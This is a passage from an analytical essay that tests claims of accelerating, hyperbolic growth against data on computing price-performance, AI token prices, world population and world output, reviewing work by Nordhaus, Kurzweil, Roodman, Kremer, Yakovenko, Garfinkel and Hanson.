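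A statistical search dated the change in trend to 1944, although the data could not rule out neighbouring years. Nordhaus estimated separate growth rates for the decades after that. The table converts these rates into doubling times for price-performance and compares them with the doubling time from Kurzweil's equation at the middle of each period.

| Period | Nordhaus: years per doubling | Kurzweil's equation: years per doubling |
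|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Kurzweil's doubling time shrinks smoothly, but in Nordhaus's data it lengthens for forty years, drops sharply after 1985 and then lengthens a little. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s.

The two series differ most for the years before the Second World War. Kurzweil's equation implies that price-performance rose about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus found a gain of perhaps tenfold from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Part of the gap may arise because Nordhaus counts the cost of running a machine as well as buying it. The early data are also poor. In 2001 Nordhaus could trace performance figures for only 10 of the 18 earliest systems, and he got no useful answers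 when he asked the people who had compiled the data about their methods. Published estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to explain the difference between a tenfold and a 6,000-fold gain.

A double exponential bends upwards on a logarithmic graph, but so does a flat stretch followed by a steep one. A smooth curve fitted to data with one sharp break will show the growth rate rising steadily, even though it rose only once. Nordhaus's series looks more like sharp breaks than a smooth curve. The growth rate jumped in the 1940s, when engineers combined stored programs, relays and vacuum tubes, and again in the mid-1980s. Neither jump looks like the gradual effect of better computers helping to design better computers.

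Between 1945–55 and 1995–2006, price-performance rose about ten-billion-fold, and its continuously compounded growth rate went from 45% to 61% a year. If the gain in price-performance caused all of that increase in the growth rate, the feedback exponent B is about 0.013. Even starting from 61% a year, a hyperbola with that exponent would take more than a century to reach its singularity. If the comparison stops at 1975–85, B is negative. The post-war record is therefore compatible with exponential growth that was faster in some decades than in others.

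Nordhaus found that growth continued almost without interruption as the industry moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors, which supports Kurzweil's theory of successive paradigms. But the fastest decade, 1985–95, came in the middle of the microprocessor era, so the acceleration didn't come from a change of paradigm.

### Tuomi's dispute with Kurzweil

Tuomi went further than Nordhaus and concluded that Moore's law "never was valid". He is persuasive about the version in which transistor counts double every 18 months. At that rate from 1971, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than it did.

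Tuomi is less persuasive about prices. Most of the studies he cites put the fall in quality-adjusted computer prices at 20% to 30% a year, which is slower than halving every 18 months. For desktop computers, he cites falls of 18% a year in 1976–89, 34% in 1989–94 and 41% in 1994–99, and converts these to halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months. The conversions are wrong. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in about 16 months, so by the late 1990s desktop prices were falling faster than the 18-month rate. Other estimates for the same years are far lower, including one of 17% a year that he quotes.

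These studies and Nordhaus disagree mostly because they define a computer differently. The usual method estimates the value of components such as memory and disks, and adjusts the price for changes in them. Nordhaus measured only how fast the machine computes. In late 2005 an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor. The other $591 paid for the disk, ports, software and box, which had improved much more slowly. Buyers therefore gained less from the whole computer than its computing speed alone would suggest. The smaller estimate of improvement is probably the right one for measuring the effect on the economy.

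Memory chip prices fell by about 41% a year in the late 1970s and 37% in the early 1980s, but by only 19% a year from 1986 to 1996. This slowdown came just as progress was speeding up in Nordhaus's series for computing.

In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil defended the long trend in computing per dollar and treated the history of Intel's transistor counts as a side issue. That is a fair answer to much of Tuomi's article, which mostly discusses integrated circuits, the fifth of Kurzweil's paradigms. But it doesn't answer Nordhaus, who used almost the same measure as Kurzweil and still found a break instead of a smooth acceleration.

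Tuomi also attributes the growth to new uses for chips. In the 1960s, chip makers could already design parts more complex than anyone knew how to use. Calculators and memory chips created a market for them, as the personal computer and the Internet did later. Demand sometimes fell between these new uses. After the boom of 1983, customers bought about a third of what they had said they would need, prices collapsed, and Intel, by Moore's account, cut a third of its workforce and closed about a dozen factories. Profits did pay for better chips, so the techno-capital loop existed, but it continued only because people outside the industry kept inventing new uses. Mollick (2006) notes that the loop had another outside influence, because companies used Moore's law to set their production goals, which helped make the forecast come true.

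### Tests on many technologies

A few researchers have asked whether other technologies behave like computing. In 2011 Béla Nagy and colleagues examined six long records of information storage, transmission and computation, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant growth rate for all six but could not reject faster-than-exponential growth, in which doubling times shrink.

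This is the best statistical support for Kurzweil's claim of acceleration, but it shares a weakness with his graph. The test would also reject a constant growth rate if growth had been slow for decades and then jumped to a new steady rate. The data would support a feedback loop only if a smooth accelerating curve fit better than a curve with one or two breaks, both on the whole record and on the data since 1945.

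In 2013 Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues tested six formulas on the records of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and electronics. They used hindcasting, fitting each formula to the early part of a record, forecasting the rest and measuring the error. Wright's law did slightly better than a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, had noticed in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built so far doubled. In general, if X is cumulative production and C is the cost of one unit,

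C ∝ X^(−b)

A 20% fall in unit cost per doubling of cumulative production corresponds to a b of 0.32. Time doesn't appear in the formula, so under the formula a factory's unit costs stop falling when it stops producing.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially as well. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, so that X ∝ e^(gt), Wright's law becomes C ∝ e^(−b·g·t), which is Moore's law with cost falling at the rate b·g. For example, if cumulative production grows by 25% a year and b is 0.32, cost falls by about 7% every year, which fits Moore's law exactly. Nagy and his colleagues found that production tended to grow exponentially, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts. Only a sudden change in production can distinguish them. If the growth of cumulative production dropped to 5% a year, Wright's law would predict a fall in cost of under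 2% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7%.

For e/acc the difference matters, because Wright's law contains a loop very like the one in Andreessen's manifesto. Lower prices bring in more buyers, the extra production teaches firms to make the product more cheaply, and prices fall again. How fast this loop runs depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Let ε be the percentage by which yearly purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Then purchases are proportional to C^(−ε), and since C ∝ X^(−b),

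dX/dt ∝ X^(b·ε)

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with B = b·ε − 1. With b = 0.32, B is positive only if ε is greater than about 3.1, meaning that a 1% price cut must raise purchases by more than 3%. Few products sustain that response for long. If the response is weaker, the loop still operates, but production grows by a smaller percentage each year unless something else, such as rising incomes, adds to demand. Learning from production is therefore good evidence for feedback, but it does little to show that growth accelerates.

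Farmer and François Lafond then asked, in 2016, how far such forecasts can be trusted. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which the cost falls each year by an average percentage that differs by technology, plus or minus a random shock that never fully reverses. They made hindcasts for 53 technologies and found that, after adjusting for how erratic each technology was, the errors all followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate how uncertain a forecast is, even for a technology with a short record. The uncertainty widens quickly with time, because the shocks accumulate and any error in the estimated average counts again every year. In the 2013 study, the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, so a forecast three times as long has about nine times the logarithmic error.

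Both results show that technologies commonly improve by a steady percentage, but not that the percentage rises. Farmer and Lafond assumed a constant average rate for each technology, and the model worked well on that assumption.

### The price of AI output

AI prices have recently fallen faster than any of these. Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price per token for models reaching a given test score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

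Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT made a similar comparison in *The Price of Progress*, also in 2025, but found a much smaller drop, with the price of a given level of performance falling five- to tenfold a year. They also found that the cost of running a whole test on the leading models had stayed level or risen. Newer models are often larger, and many write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of a token falls tenfold while the number of tokens per task rises twentyfold, the cost of the task doubles.

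These findings can all be true because a fixed level of ability gets cheaper very quickly while customers keep moving to models that do more and cost more. For the loop, the falling price matters if old abilities are enough to raise output, and the move to more expensive models matters if new uses need the best model available. The records cover only a few years, which is far too short to show whether the rate of decline is rising. They also measure what companies charge, which can fall because of a price war.

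### The technologies that don't follow the curve

Most published trend lines are for technologies that improved, because people rarely chart those that didn't. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and openly dropped 13 whose costs had shown no statistically significant fall, because they wanted to study how improvement proceeds. Their results therefore apply only to technologies already shown to be improving.

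Some important technologies have not become steadily cheaper. The inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated for more than a century without a lasting trend, and nuclear power stations in the United States became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. Electricity did become cheaper, but its price relative to wages fell by about 6% a year over its first half-century, compared with 47% a year for computing after the Second World War. Nordhaus, who makes this comparison, knows of no other good or service with a record like that of computers.

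Coal is not a counterexample to the narrower version of Kurzweil's law, but the effect of information technologies on the whole economy depends partly on their share of it. Nordhaus reasons that, to a first approximation, better equipment benefits the economy in proportion to its share of all capital. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of American capital in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000.

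## Hyperbolic curves fitted to population and world output

Since 1960, several researchers have fitted hyperbolas to world population or gross world product rather than to single technologies. These records cover thousands of years, long enough for a hyperbola to differ clearly from an exponential.

### The 1960 doomsday forecast

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, compared people with fruit flies in a milk bottle and bacteria in a dish, which multiply more slowly as they get crowded because they compete for food. People can communicate and so form coalitions, and a large coalition can act almost like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger human population might therefore grow at a higher percentage rate.

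To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. They fitted the curve

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where N is population and t₀ is the date at which it becomes infinite. The best fit had a K of 1.79 × 10^11, a k of 0.99 and a t₀ of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The feedback exponent B is 1/k, or 1.01, so a world with twice as many people grew at about twice the rate. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

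The date 2026.87 is Friday, 13 November 2026, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The estimate had a margin of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was plainly a joke.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" is more serious about the year than the day. It calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It puts its own error at about ten years, because it extrapolates only 4% beyond the last observation. But that 4% is a share of the years since Christ. One axis of the paper's own graph shows the logarithm of the years remaining, which puts doomsday infinitely far from the last data point. The calculations for past rulers show only that the pattern held until 1958.

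Running the curve backwards gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is at least conceivable. But it also puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so the equation needed a limit on its range in the past as well as in the future.

Von Foerster and his colleagues expected technology to keep feeding everyone, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". They wanted societies to cut the birth rate by about half, to just above two children per family, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families among the proposals. So they believed in a very strong feedback loop, but thought people could stop it.

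### Population since 1960

The forecast did well for about three decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, population was slightly above the formula's prediction. Growth had peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year, above the 1.7% the formula required at the time.

According to Roodman, the growth rate had fallen by half by 2020. The average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The formula gives 7.0 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 54 billion for 2023, when the World Bank counted 8.06 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, it gives about 1.7 trillion. If growth has continued at roughly 1% a year, the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

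The falling growth rate is stronger evidence against the theory than the missed date. Population has more than doubled since 1968, so with a B of 1 it should now be growing at more than 4% a year. Instead, the growth rate fell as population rose. Couples in most countries had fewer children while they were getting richer, without being forced to by famine or crowding, though some governments, notably China's, pushed them to.

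Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) argues that the slowdown in population growth ended the trend toward a singularity. But the hyperbola could still hold for the economy, since world output kept growing afterward.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic explanation for hyperbolic growth. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike an axe. If everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, a population twice as large will have twice as many ideas, and all its members can benefit from each one. Better techniques produce more food, and in a poor society more food means more surviving children, who have ideas in turn.

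Suppose the amount of land is fixed, and output Y depends on technology A and population P:

Y = A · P^α

Here α is below 1, because each extra farmer on the same land adds less output than the one before. Thomas Malthus argued that population rises when income per person is above subsistence and falls when it is below. Income per person, which is A · P^(α−1), therefore stays roughly constant, so P must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as A. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

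If the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, the growth rate of population must also be proportional to the number of people. This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1. The result assumes that each person's ideas raise productivity by the same percentage however advanced technology already is. If improvements get harder to find, B is smaller.

Kremer used population estimates going back a million years and regressed the growth rate in each interval on the population at its start. Roodman reports that data up to 1960 gave a B of 1.22 (standard error 0.11) and that another version gave 1.03. Both are close enough to 1 to be compatible with the theory.

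A single worldwide series can't separate the effect of size from the effect of time, however. Kremer's second test deals with this problem better. Rising seas at the end of the last Ice Age cut the land bridges between several inhabited regions. The largest was the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. These regions had almost no contact for about ten thousand years. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further.

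By 1500 the regions ranked in the predicted order. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions would fall into that order by chance only once in 120 times. All five had the same amount of time, so time alone can't explain the differences.

But the regions differed in more than size. The Old World had most of the large animals that people could domesticate, and much of Australia is desert. Africa south of the Sahara had limited contact with Eurasia, so treating the Old World as one region favors the theory. Roodman considered fitting his own model to separate regions as an independent test but gave up because Eurasia dominates the world total throughout and because the figures for the Americas before European contact are too few and too uncertain.

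Kremer's loop also differs from the techno-capital loop because extra output becomes extra people, and nobody has to earn a profit or invest in research. A good fit over thousands of years of subsistence farming is therefore only indirect evidence that profits feed back into technology strongly enough to accelerate growth.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman fitted the growth equation to output instead of population because he thinks output better reflects how much a society can innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the early part of the series mostly tracks rough estimates of population.

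Kremer's method adds a single random error to each observation. But a plague makes the economy smaller, and under the theory a smaller economy then grows more slowly, so the damage compounds long before the next data point. Roodman therefore let random shocks arrive at every instant and affect all later growth. The mathematics resembles what financial economists use to price stock options:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

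Y is world output, and dY is its change over a tiny interval dt. The first term is the hyperbolic growth equation. The second allows for steady decay, as when people forget skills or tools wear out. δ is negative in the fits that Roodman reports in detail. In the last term, dW is a random shock and σ sets the size of the shocks.

Dividing through by output, Y, gives the growth rate, in which the feedback term is proportional to Y^B and the shocks are proportional to Y^(B/2). The feedback term therefore grows much faster than the shocks as the economy gets bigger. Between 10,000 BCE and 2019, output rose about 46,000-fold. With a B of 0.55, that made the feedback term about 375 times as large and the shocks only about 19 times as large.

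Roodman tested his method and Kremer's on simulated histories with a known value of B. Estimates from Roodman's method had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's. He concedes that the test favoured his method because he generated the histories from his own equation.

For the real data, his preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. An economy four times as large would grow a little more than twice as fast. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, so the actual path looks like a typical outcome of the equation. In the median history simulated from 2019 output, output becomes infinite in 2047. The 95% confidence range for that median extends 16 years either way.

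These numbers depend somewhat on the data used. Roodman preferred to start in 10,000 BCE because he thinks the invention of language, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. He used one observation per decade after 1950 because economies tend to return to trend after a boom or slump, which can bias B downwards in yearly data. With other start dates and yearly data, B ranged from 0.43 to 0.63. He reports two alternative median dates, 2041 and 2060. Raising or lowering the ancient figures by a published measure of their uncertainty moved the date by four years at most.

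The equation works much worse for other series. For population, the median projected explosion is in 2175, with a standard error of about 48 years. When Roodman fitted the equation to income per person, the median simulated history exploded by 6600 BCE. He had warned that it suits total output better, since income per person isn't itself reinvested. But most people think of economic progress as rising income per person, and a single feedback equation can't reproduce that series' long stagnation and sudden rise.

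### The odds of 1 in 10^69

Roodman calculates that, starting from 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. That is less likely than winning the jackpot in a large national lottery eight times in a row with one ticket each time, if each ticket has about a 1 in 10^8 chance.

The figure assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct. Under the equation, with a positive B and steady decay, an economy must either explode or shrink towards zero. Steady 3% growth for ever has zero probability, as does growth that levels off. The 1 in 10^69 is therefore the chance that bad luck will shrink the world economy so far that decay overwhelms the feedback. That would take an extraordinary run of disasters, since the feedback's push is now hundreds of times stronger than in the Stone Age.

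When Roodman added three estimates from before 10,000 BCE and used yearly figures after 1950, the probability of no explosion fell by about 70 powers of ten, to 5 × 10^−139. A figure that changes this much after a modest change in the data is not a reliable measure of the real odds.

A forecaster also has to allow for the equation being wrong. Someone who is 90% sure that it will keep holding, and who gives an explosion a 5% chance if it doesn't, should put the probability of no explosion at about 9.5%. Almost all of that comes from doubt about the equation, which the 10^−69 estimate leaves out. Roodman notes that his simulations also allow for random events and imprecise parameter estimates but not for a mistaken structure. The margin of 16 years around 2047 doesn't account for a mistaken structure either.

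He takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could shoot upwards, collapse or do both in turn, not as a forecast of infinite output in 2047. He contrasts this with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, which he thinks relies too heavily on the last two centuries.

### How well the fit predicted later output

Roodman's own test shows where the equation fails. For each date, he fitted the equation only to earlier data, simulated 10,000 histories up to that date, and calculated the percentile at which actual output fell among them. If the equation were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and would be independent of one another.

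To predict output in 1820, he used data up to 1700. Actual output was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Industrial growth was therefore faster than the earlier record implied, even after the equation had been fitted to its first decades. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations.

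A single result at the 95th percentile is weak evidence. In an abstract of his 2020 draft, Roodman puts the two-tailed probability of the nineteenth-century surge at about 0.1. Three consecutive results above the 90th percentile are stronger evidence. If the results were independent, the chance that any particular three would all be that high is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of such a run anywhere among his 14 test dates is at most about 1 in 80.

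The errors also run in opposite directions, with the growth rate first rising much faster than the smooth curve predicted, then levelling off when the curve predicted further increases. Nordhaus's computing data, discussed in the previous section, similarly show a sudden jump in the growth rate where Kurzweil drew a smooth acceleration. One large speed-up followed by a steady new rate would produce this pattern.

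The forecast date has also moved later. When Roodman fitted the equation to data ending in 2000, the median explosion date was 2031, 31 years away. With data to 2019, it was 2047, 28 years away, so the forecast explosion was only three years closer after 19 years. An alternative output series by the economist Brad DeLong, also ending in 2000, gave a median of 2022.

### The growth rate that a 2047 singularity requires

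Turning round the formula for the time left gives the growth rate that a given date requires, and helps to explain why the date keeps receding:

growth rate = 1 / (B × time left)

With a B of 0.552 and 28 years between 2019 and 2047, the world economy should have been growing at 1 / (0.552 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, in 2019. The formula leaves out decay and random shocks, but these are small compared with the feedback at the economy's present size. The next table also applies the formula to both ends of Roodman's confidence range.

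| Year of the singularity | Years left from 2019 | Growth rate required in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 12 | 15.1% |
| 2047 | 28 | 6.5% |
| 2063 | 44 | 4.1% |

By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. That is little more than half the rate that a 2047 singularity would require by 2019, and it is below the rate required for even the latest date in his range. On the curve that leads to 2047, growth would have risen from about 3.9% in 2000, and output would have grown about 2.6-fold by 2019.

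Putting the actual growth rate into the formula, with the same B, moves the singularity to the late 2060s. Even that date assumes that growth starts to accelerate immediately. If growth stays at 3.7%, the singularity remains about 49 years away, so its date moves one year later every year. This is close to what happened between Roodman's fit for 2000 and his fit for 2019.

The fitted B of 0.55 is therefore an average over twelve thousand years and doesn't describe the most recent decades. At that value, the rough doubling of output after 2000 should have raised the growth rate by almost half, but Roodman's results show no such rise. He leaves open whether this is a permanent change or a pause of a century or so, and notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

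### Yakovenko's stages of population growth

Roodman's equation treats the whole record as one process. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, instead looked for the dates at which the pattern changed. Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, used population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Up to 2000, he describes them with one equation and two sets of numbers:

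growth rate = (1/T) · (1 + N/N_B)

When population N is much smaller than N_B, the second term hardly matters and growth is exponential at the rate 1/T. Once N is much larger than N_B, the growth rate is nearly proportional to population and the curve becomes a hyperbola. The equation can therefore look exponential for thousands of years before the acceleration shows.

| Period | Population growth in Yakovenko's fit | Date at which the fitted curve becomes infinite |
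|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Nearly constant, about 0.04% a year | Too early to tell |
| 3000 BCE–1700 CE | Rises slowly, to about 0.09% a year | 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Starts at about 0.4% a year and follows a hyperbola | 2030 |
| After 2000 | Falls below the hyperbola | None |

The first two rows use a T of 2,800 years and an N_B of 0.39 billion people, and the third uses 593 years and 0.44 billion. The two curves cross in 1693, at about 0.58 billion people, where the growth rate roughly quadruples.

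Yakovenko estimates that without the change around 1700, there would be about 0.8 billion people today and the singularity would be more than a thousand years away. The hyperbola whose singularity falls in our own time therefore describes only about three centuries, contrary to what von Foerster and his colleagues assumed. They could fit two thousand years with one curve partly because they had few early estimates and their graph squeezed the distant past into a small space.

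If size alone drove the growth rate, that rate should not have quadrupled while population barely changed. Something else must have happened around 1700, and Yakovenko thinks it was the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. He supports this with a nearly straight-line relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. This explanation is less convincing than the break in his data, because any two quantities that accelerate over the same centuries will look related in this way. Also, few countries outside Britain burned much coal in 1700, and China's population grew quickly in the eighteenth century without an industrial revolution.

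The singularity date also depends on the choice of exponent. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population with three assumed dates, and the best B was about 1.14 for 2030, 0.99 for 2040 and 0.88 for 2050. Yakovenko reports that the later dates also fit the data up to 2000 reasonably well. He prefers 2030 because it works best with his formula for what happened afterwards.

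To find the end of hyperbolic growth, Yakovenko plots 1/N, the inverse of population. On this graph a hyperbola with a B of 1 is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. After 2000, the data points lift away from the line. He replaces it with a curve that approaches zero, turns and rises again:

1/N = √((t₀ − t)² + τ²) / C

Here t₀ is 2030, C is a constant and τ is a fitted width of 32 years. Far from 2030, τ hardly matters and the curve is close to an ordinary hyperbola. The square root can't fall below τ, so population peaks in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. His fit gives a peak of 8.23 billion people and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

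The decline mirrors the rise because t₀ − t appears only as a square. The fit used no data on falling world population, so the forecast for 2062 is roughly the population of 1998, which is about as far before the peak as 2062 is after it.

Yakovenko proposes that the turning point came because population growth can't speed up once its characteristic time falls to about a human lifetime. In his fit, the shortest characteristic time is 64 years, which caps growth at about 1.6% a year. Actual growth exceeded that cap, reaching 2.1% in 1968.

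His predicted peak was probably too low as well. The world had 8.06 billion people in 2023, only about 170 million below the maximum he expected by 2030. At 1% growth a year, the world adds that many people in about two years, so the population probably passed his maximum in 2025. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion people.

Yakovenko argues that the UN has been moving its expected population peak closer to the present and probably will again, and that his date roughly matches some of the lowest scenarios. He adds that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings, but the UN's central projection puts the peak more than five decades after his.

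## How far the ancient data support a hyperbola

The hyperbolas of von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman rely on figures for centuries when few governments counted people and nobody measured output. How strongly a good fit supports a hyperbola depends on how scholars arrived at those figures.

### Where the figures before 1800 come from

Ancient China and Rome held censuses, as Roodman notes in his account for Open Philanthropy, but historians still dispute whether the Roman totals cover all citizens or only adult men. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post on an ancient-history blog, serious estimates of the empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three. For the Americas in 1492, estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

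For most other places and dates, the popular series draw on one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, documents the borrowing. Kremer took most of his figures from the atlas. The economic historian Angus Maddison made some estimates of his own, but used the atlas to fill gaps and relied heavily on it for everything before 1500.

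The HYDE database, which Kees Klein Goldewijk and colleagues built, maps population and farmland over about 12,000 years. *An Integrative Approach to Estimating Productivity in Past Societies Using Seshat* (2021) notes that Goldewijk's reconstructions of farming ultimately derive from population estimates such as McEvedy and Jones's, so any agreement between these series comes partly from their shared source.

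Output before 1800 is usually estimated by multiplying population by an income close to subsistence. In *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, DeLong defends the assumption of low income. World population grew by only 0.08% a year on average as it rose from about 15 million to about 500 million, whereas a pre-industrial society free of hardship could have grown by about 1.4% a year. Skeletons from the period are also about four inches shorter than they should be. This is a good argument for the assumption, but because the output estimates are calculated from population, a hyperbola that fits both has passed only one test before 1800.

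### Guinnane's critique of the atlas

Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that many of the figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas are little more than guesses and that they miss all the research since 1978. McEvedy and Jones partly admitted to guessing, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Economists used the figures anyway, and the Long Now Foundation names Daron Acemoğlu and Oded Galor among the prominent scholars who relied on them.

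Two of Guinnane's criticisms matter especially for growth curves. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so using those population figures to measure the economy is circular. They also rounded, which can create both false stagnation and sudden jumps. Suppose a region's population rises from 1.6 to 2.4 million over several centuries. Rounded to the nearest million, both figures are 2 million, so growth appears to be zero. If the population then grows by another 200,000, the rounded figure becomes 3 million, and growth appears to be 50%.

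World totals should be somewhat more accurate than figures for single countries, because independent errors partly cancel. But errors from a shared assumption would remain, and Book and Sword contends that McEvedy and Jones expected population to grow exponentially and chose numbers accordingly. If so, a hyperbola or an exponential fitted to their atlas is weak evidence of how population actually grew.

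Guinnane concludes that econometric results based on the atlas are unreliable. In the 2021 version of his paper, he added that researchers' willingness to use such data discourages anyone from producing better data.

### Garfinkel's regressions

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the world economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century, which he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Those years make up about four-fifths of the time since farming began.

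Garfinkel then took the population figures at face value and fitted Roodman's growth equation to them. With data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes the value of about 1 that Kremer found but includes zero, which would mean exponential growth.

World population rose about 145-fold over that period on the standard figures. If B were 0.5, that rise would have increased the growth rate twelvefold, and if B were −0.2, it would have cut the rate by almost two-thirds. So the data from before 1700 are compatible with either a large acceleration or a substantial slowdown.

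The result also depends on how much weight each observation gets. When Garfinkel gave long intervals more weight, B was significantly above zero for most of the period, though still below 1. But most of this effect came from one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, and both of those dates fall in the stretch that Garfinkel traced to one paragraph. Without that observation, B wasn't significantly above zero until about the Industrial Revolution.

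The regression may understate B because random errors in the population estimates bias it downward. If the estimate for some date is too high, growth over the following interval will look too slow, so large populations will seem to grow more slowly than they did. With data this poor, the bias could be considerable. Garfinkel's interval is therefore only weak evidence against acceleration, though the hyperbolic fits are also weak evidence for it.

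Adding data after 1700 makes B clearly positive, but a single jump in the growth rate would do the same, as with the computing records. Garfinkel notes that if population hadn't grown at all before 1700 and had then grown at a steady 2%, the regression would still give a B well above zero.

He concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence this continued an older trend, and that a single transition fits the data at least as well. He also doubts Kremer's explanation, in which more people produce more ideas. China had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain and was about as advanced, yet the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution came overwhelmingly from Britain. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 also seems to have come from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets rather than better machines.

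### Hanson's exponential eras

Economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) treats the history of the world economy as a series of eras, each with a constant growth rate. A new way of growing starts as a tiny part of the old economy, keeps expanding faster than the rest, and eventually dominates.

To combine an old sector x with a new sector y, he used the formula

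total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two sectors simply add up. A large a makes the change of era abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very slow. The best fit for world output was:

| Era | Years for output to double | Date the era became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 |

The fitted a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson finds this difference plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry then improved farming.

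His curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But his curve has eight adjustable parameters (three starting sizes, three growth rates and two values of a), while the hyperbola has two or three, so his should fit much better.

Hanson's data are no sounder than Kremer's. He took DeLong's output series, which uses the atlas back to 10,000 BCE, and replaced the older figures with two estimates based largely on genetic evidence. The 224,000-year doubling time is therefore close to a line through a handful of points. Hanson also explains that DeLong estimated incomes in earlier centuries from a simple linear relation between the growth rate of world population and world income per person from roughly 1850 to 1950. Because DeLong's output figures depend partly on population growth rates, they are an awkward test of whether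 output drives growth.

Hanson's model, like Roodman's hyperbola, predicted a speed-up in the early twenty-first century that hasn't come. In Hanson's model, output should grow about 5.5% a year, halfway between the farming and industrial rates, on the date when the two sectors contribute equally, which he put at 2020. World output actually grew about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

### Christiano's and Roodman's replies

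The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying beneath Garfinkel's post, thought Garfinkel gave too much credit to the idea of separate eras of exponential growth. Even if growth switches instantly from one era to the next, a model with three exponentials has six adjustable numbers (a starting size, three growth rates and two dates), while the plain hyperbolic equation has three. Any particular set of eras is therefore less probable before looking at the data, and must fit noticeably better to become as probable as the hyperbola.

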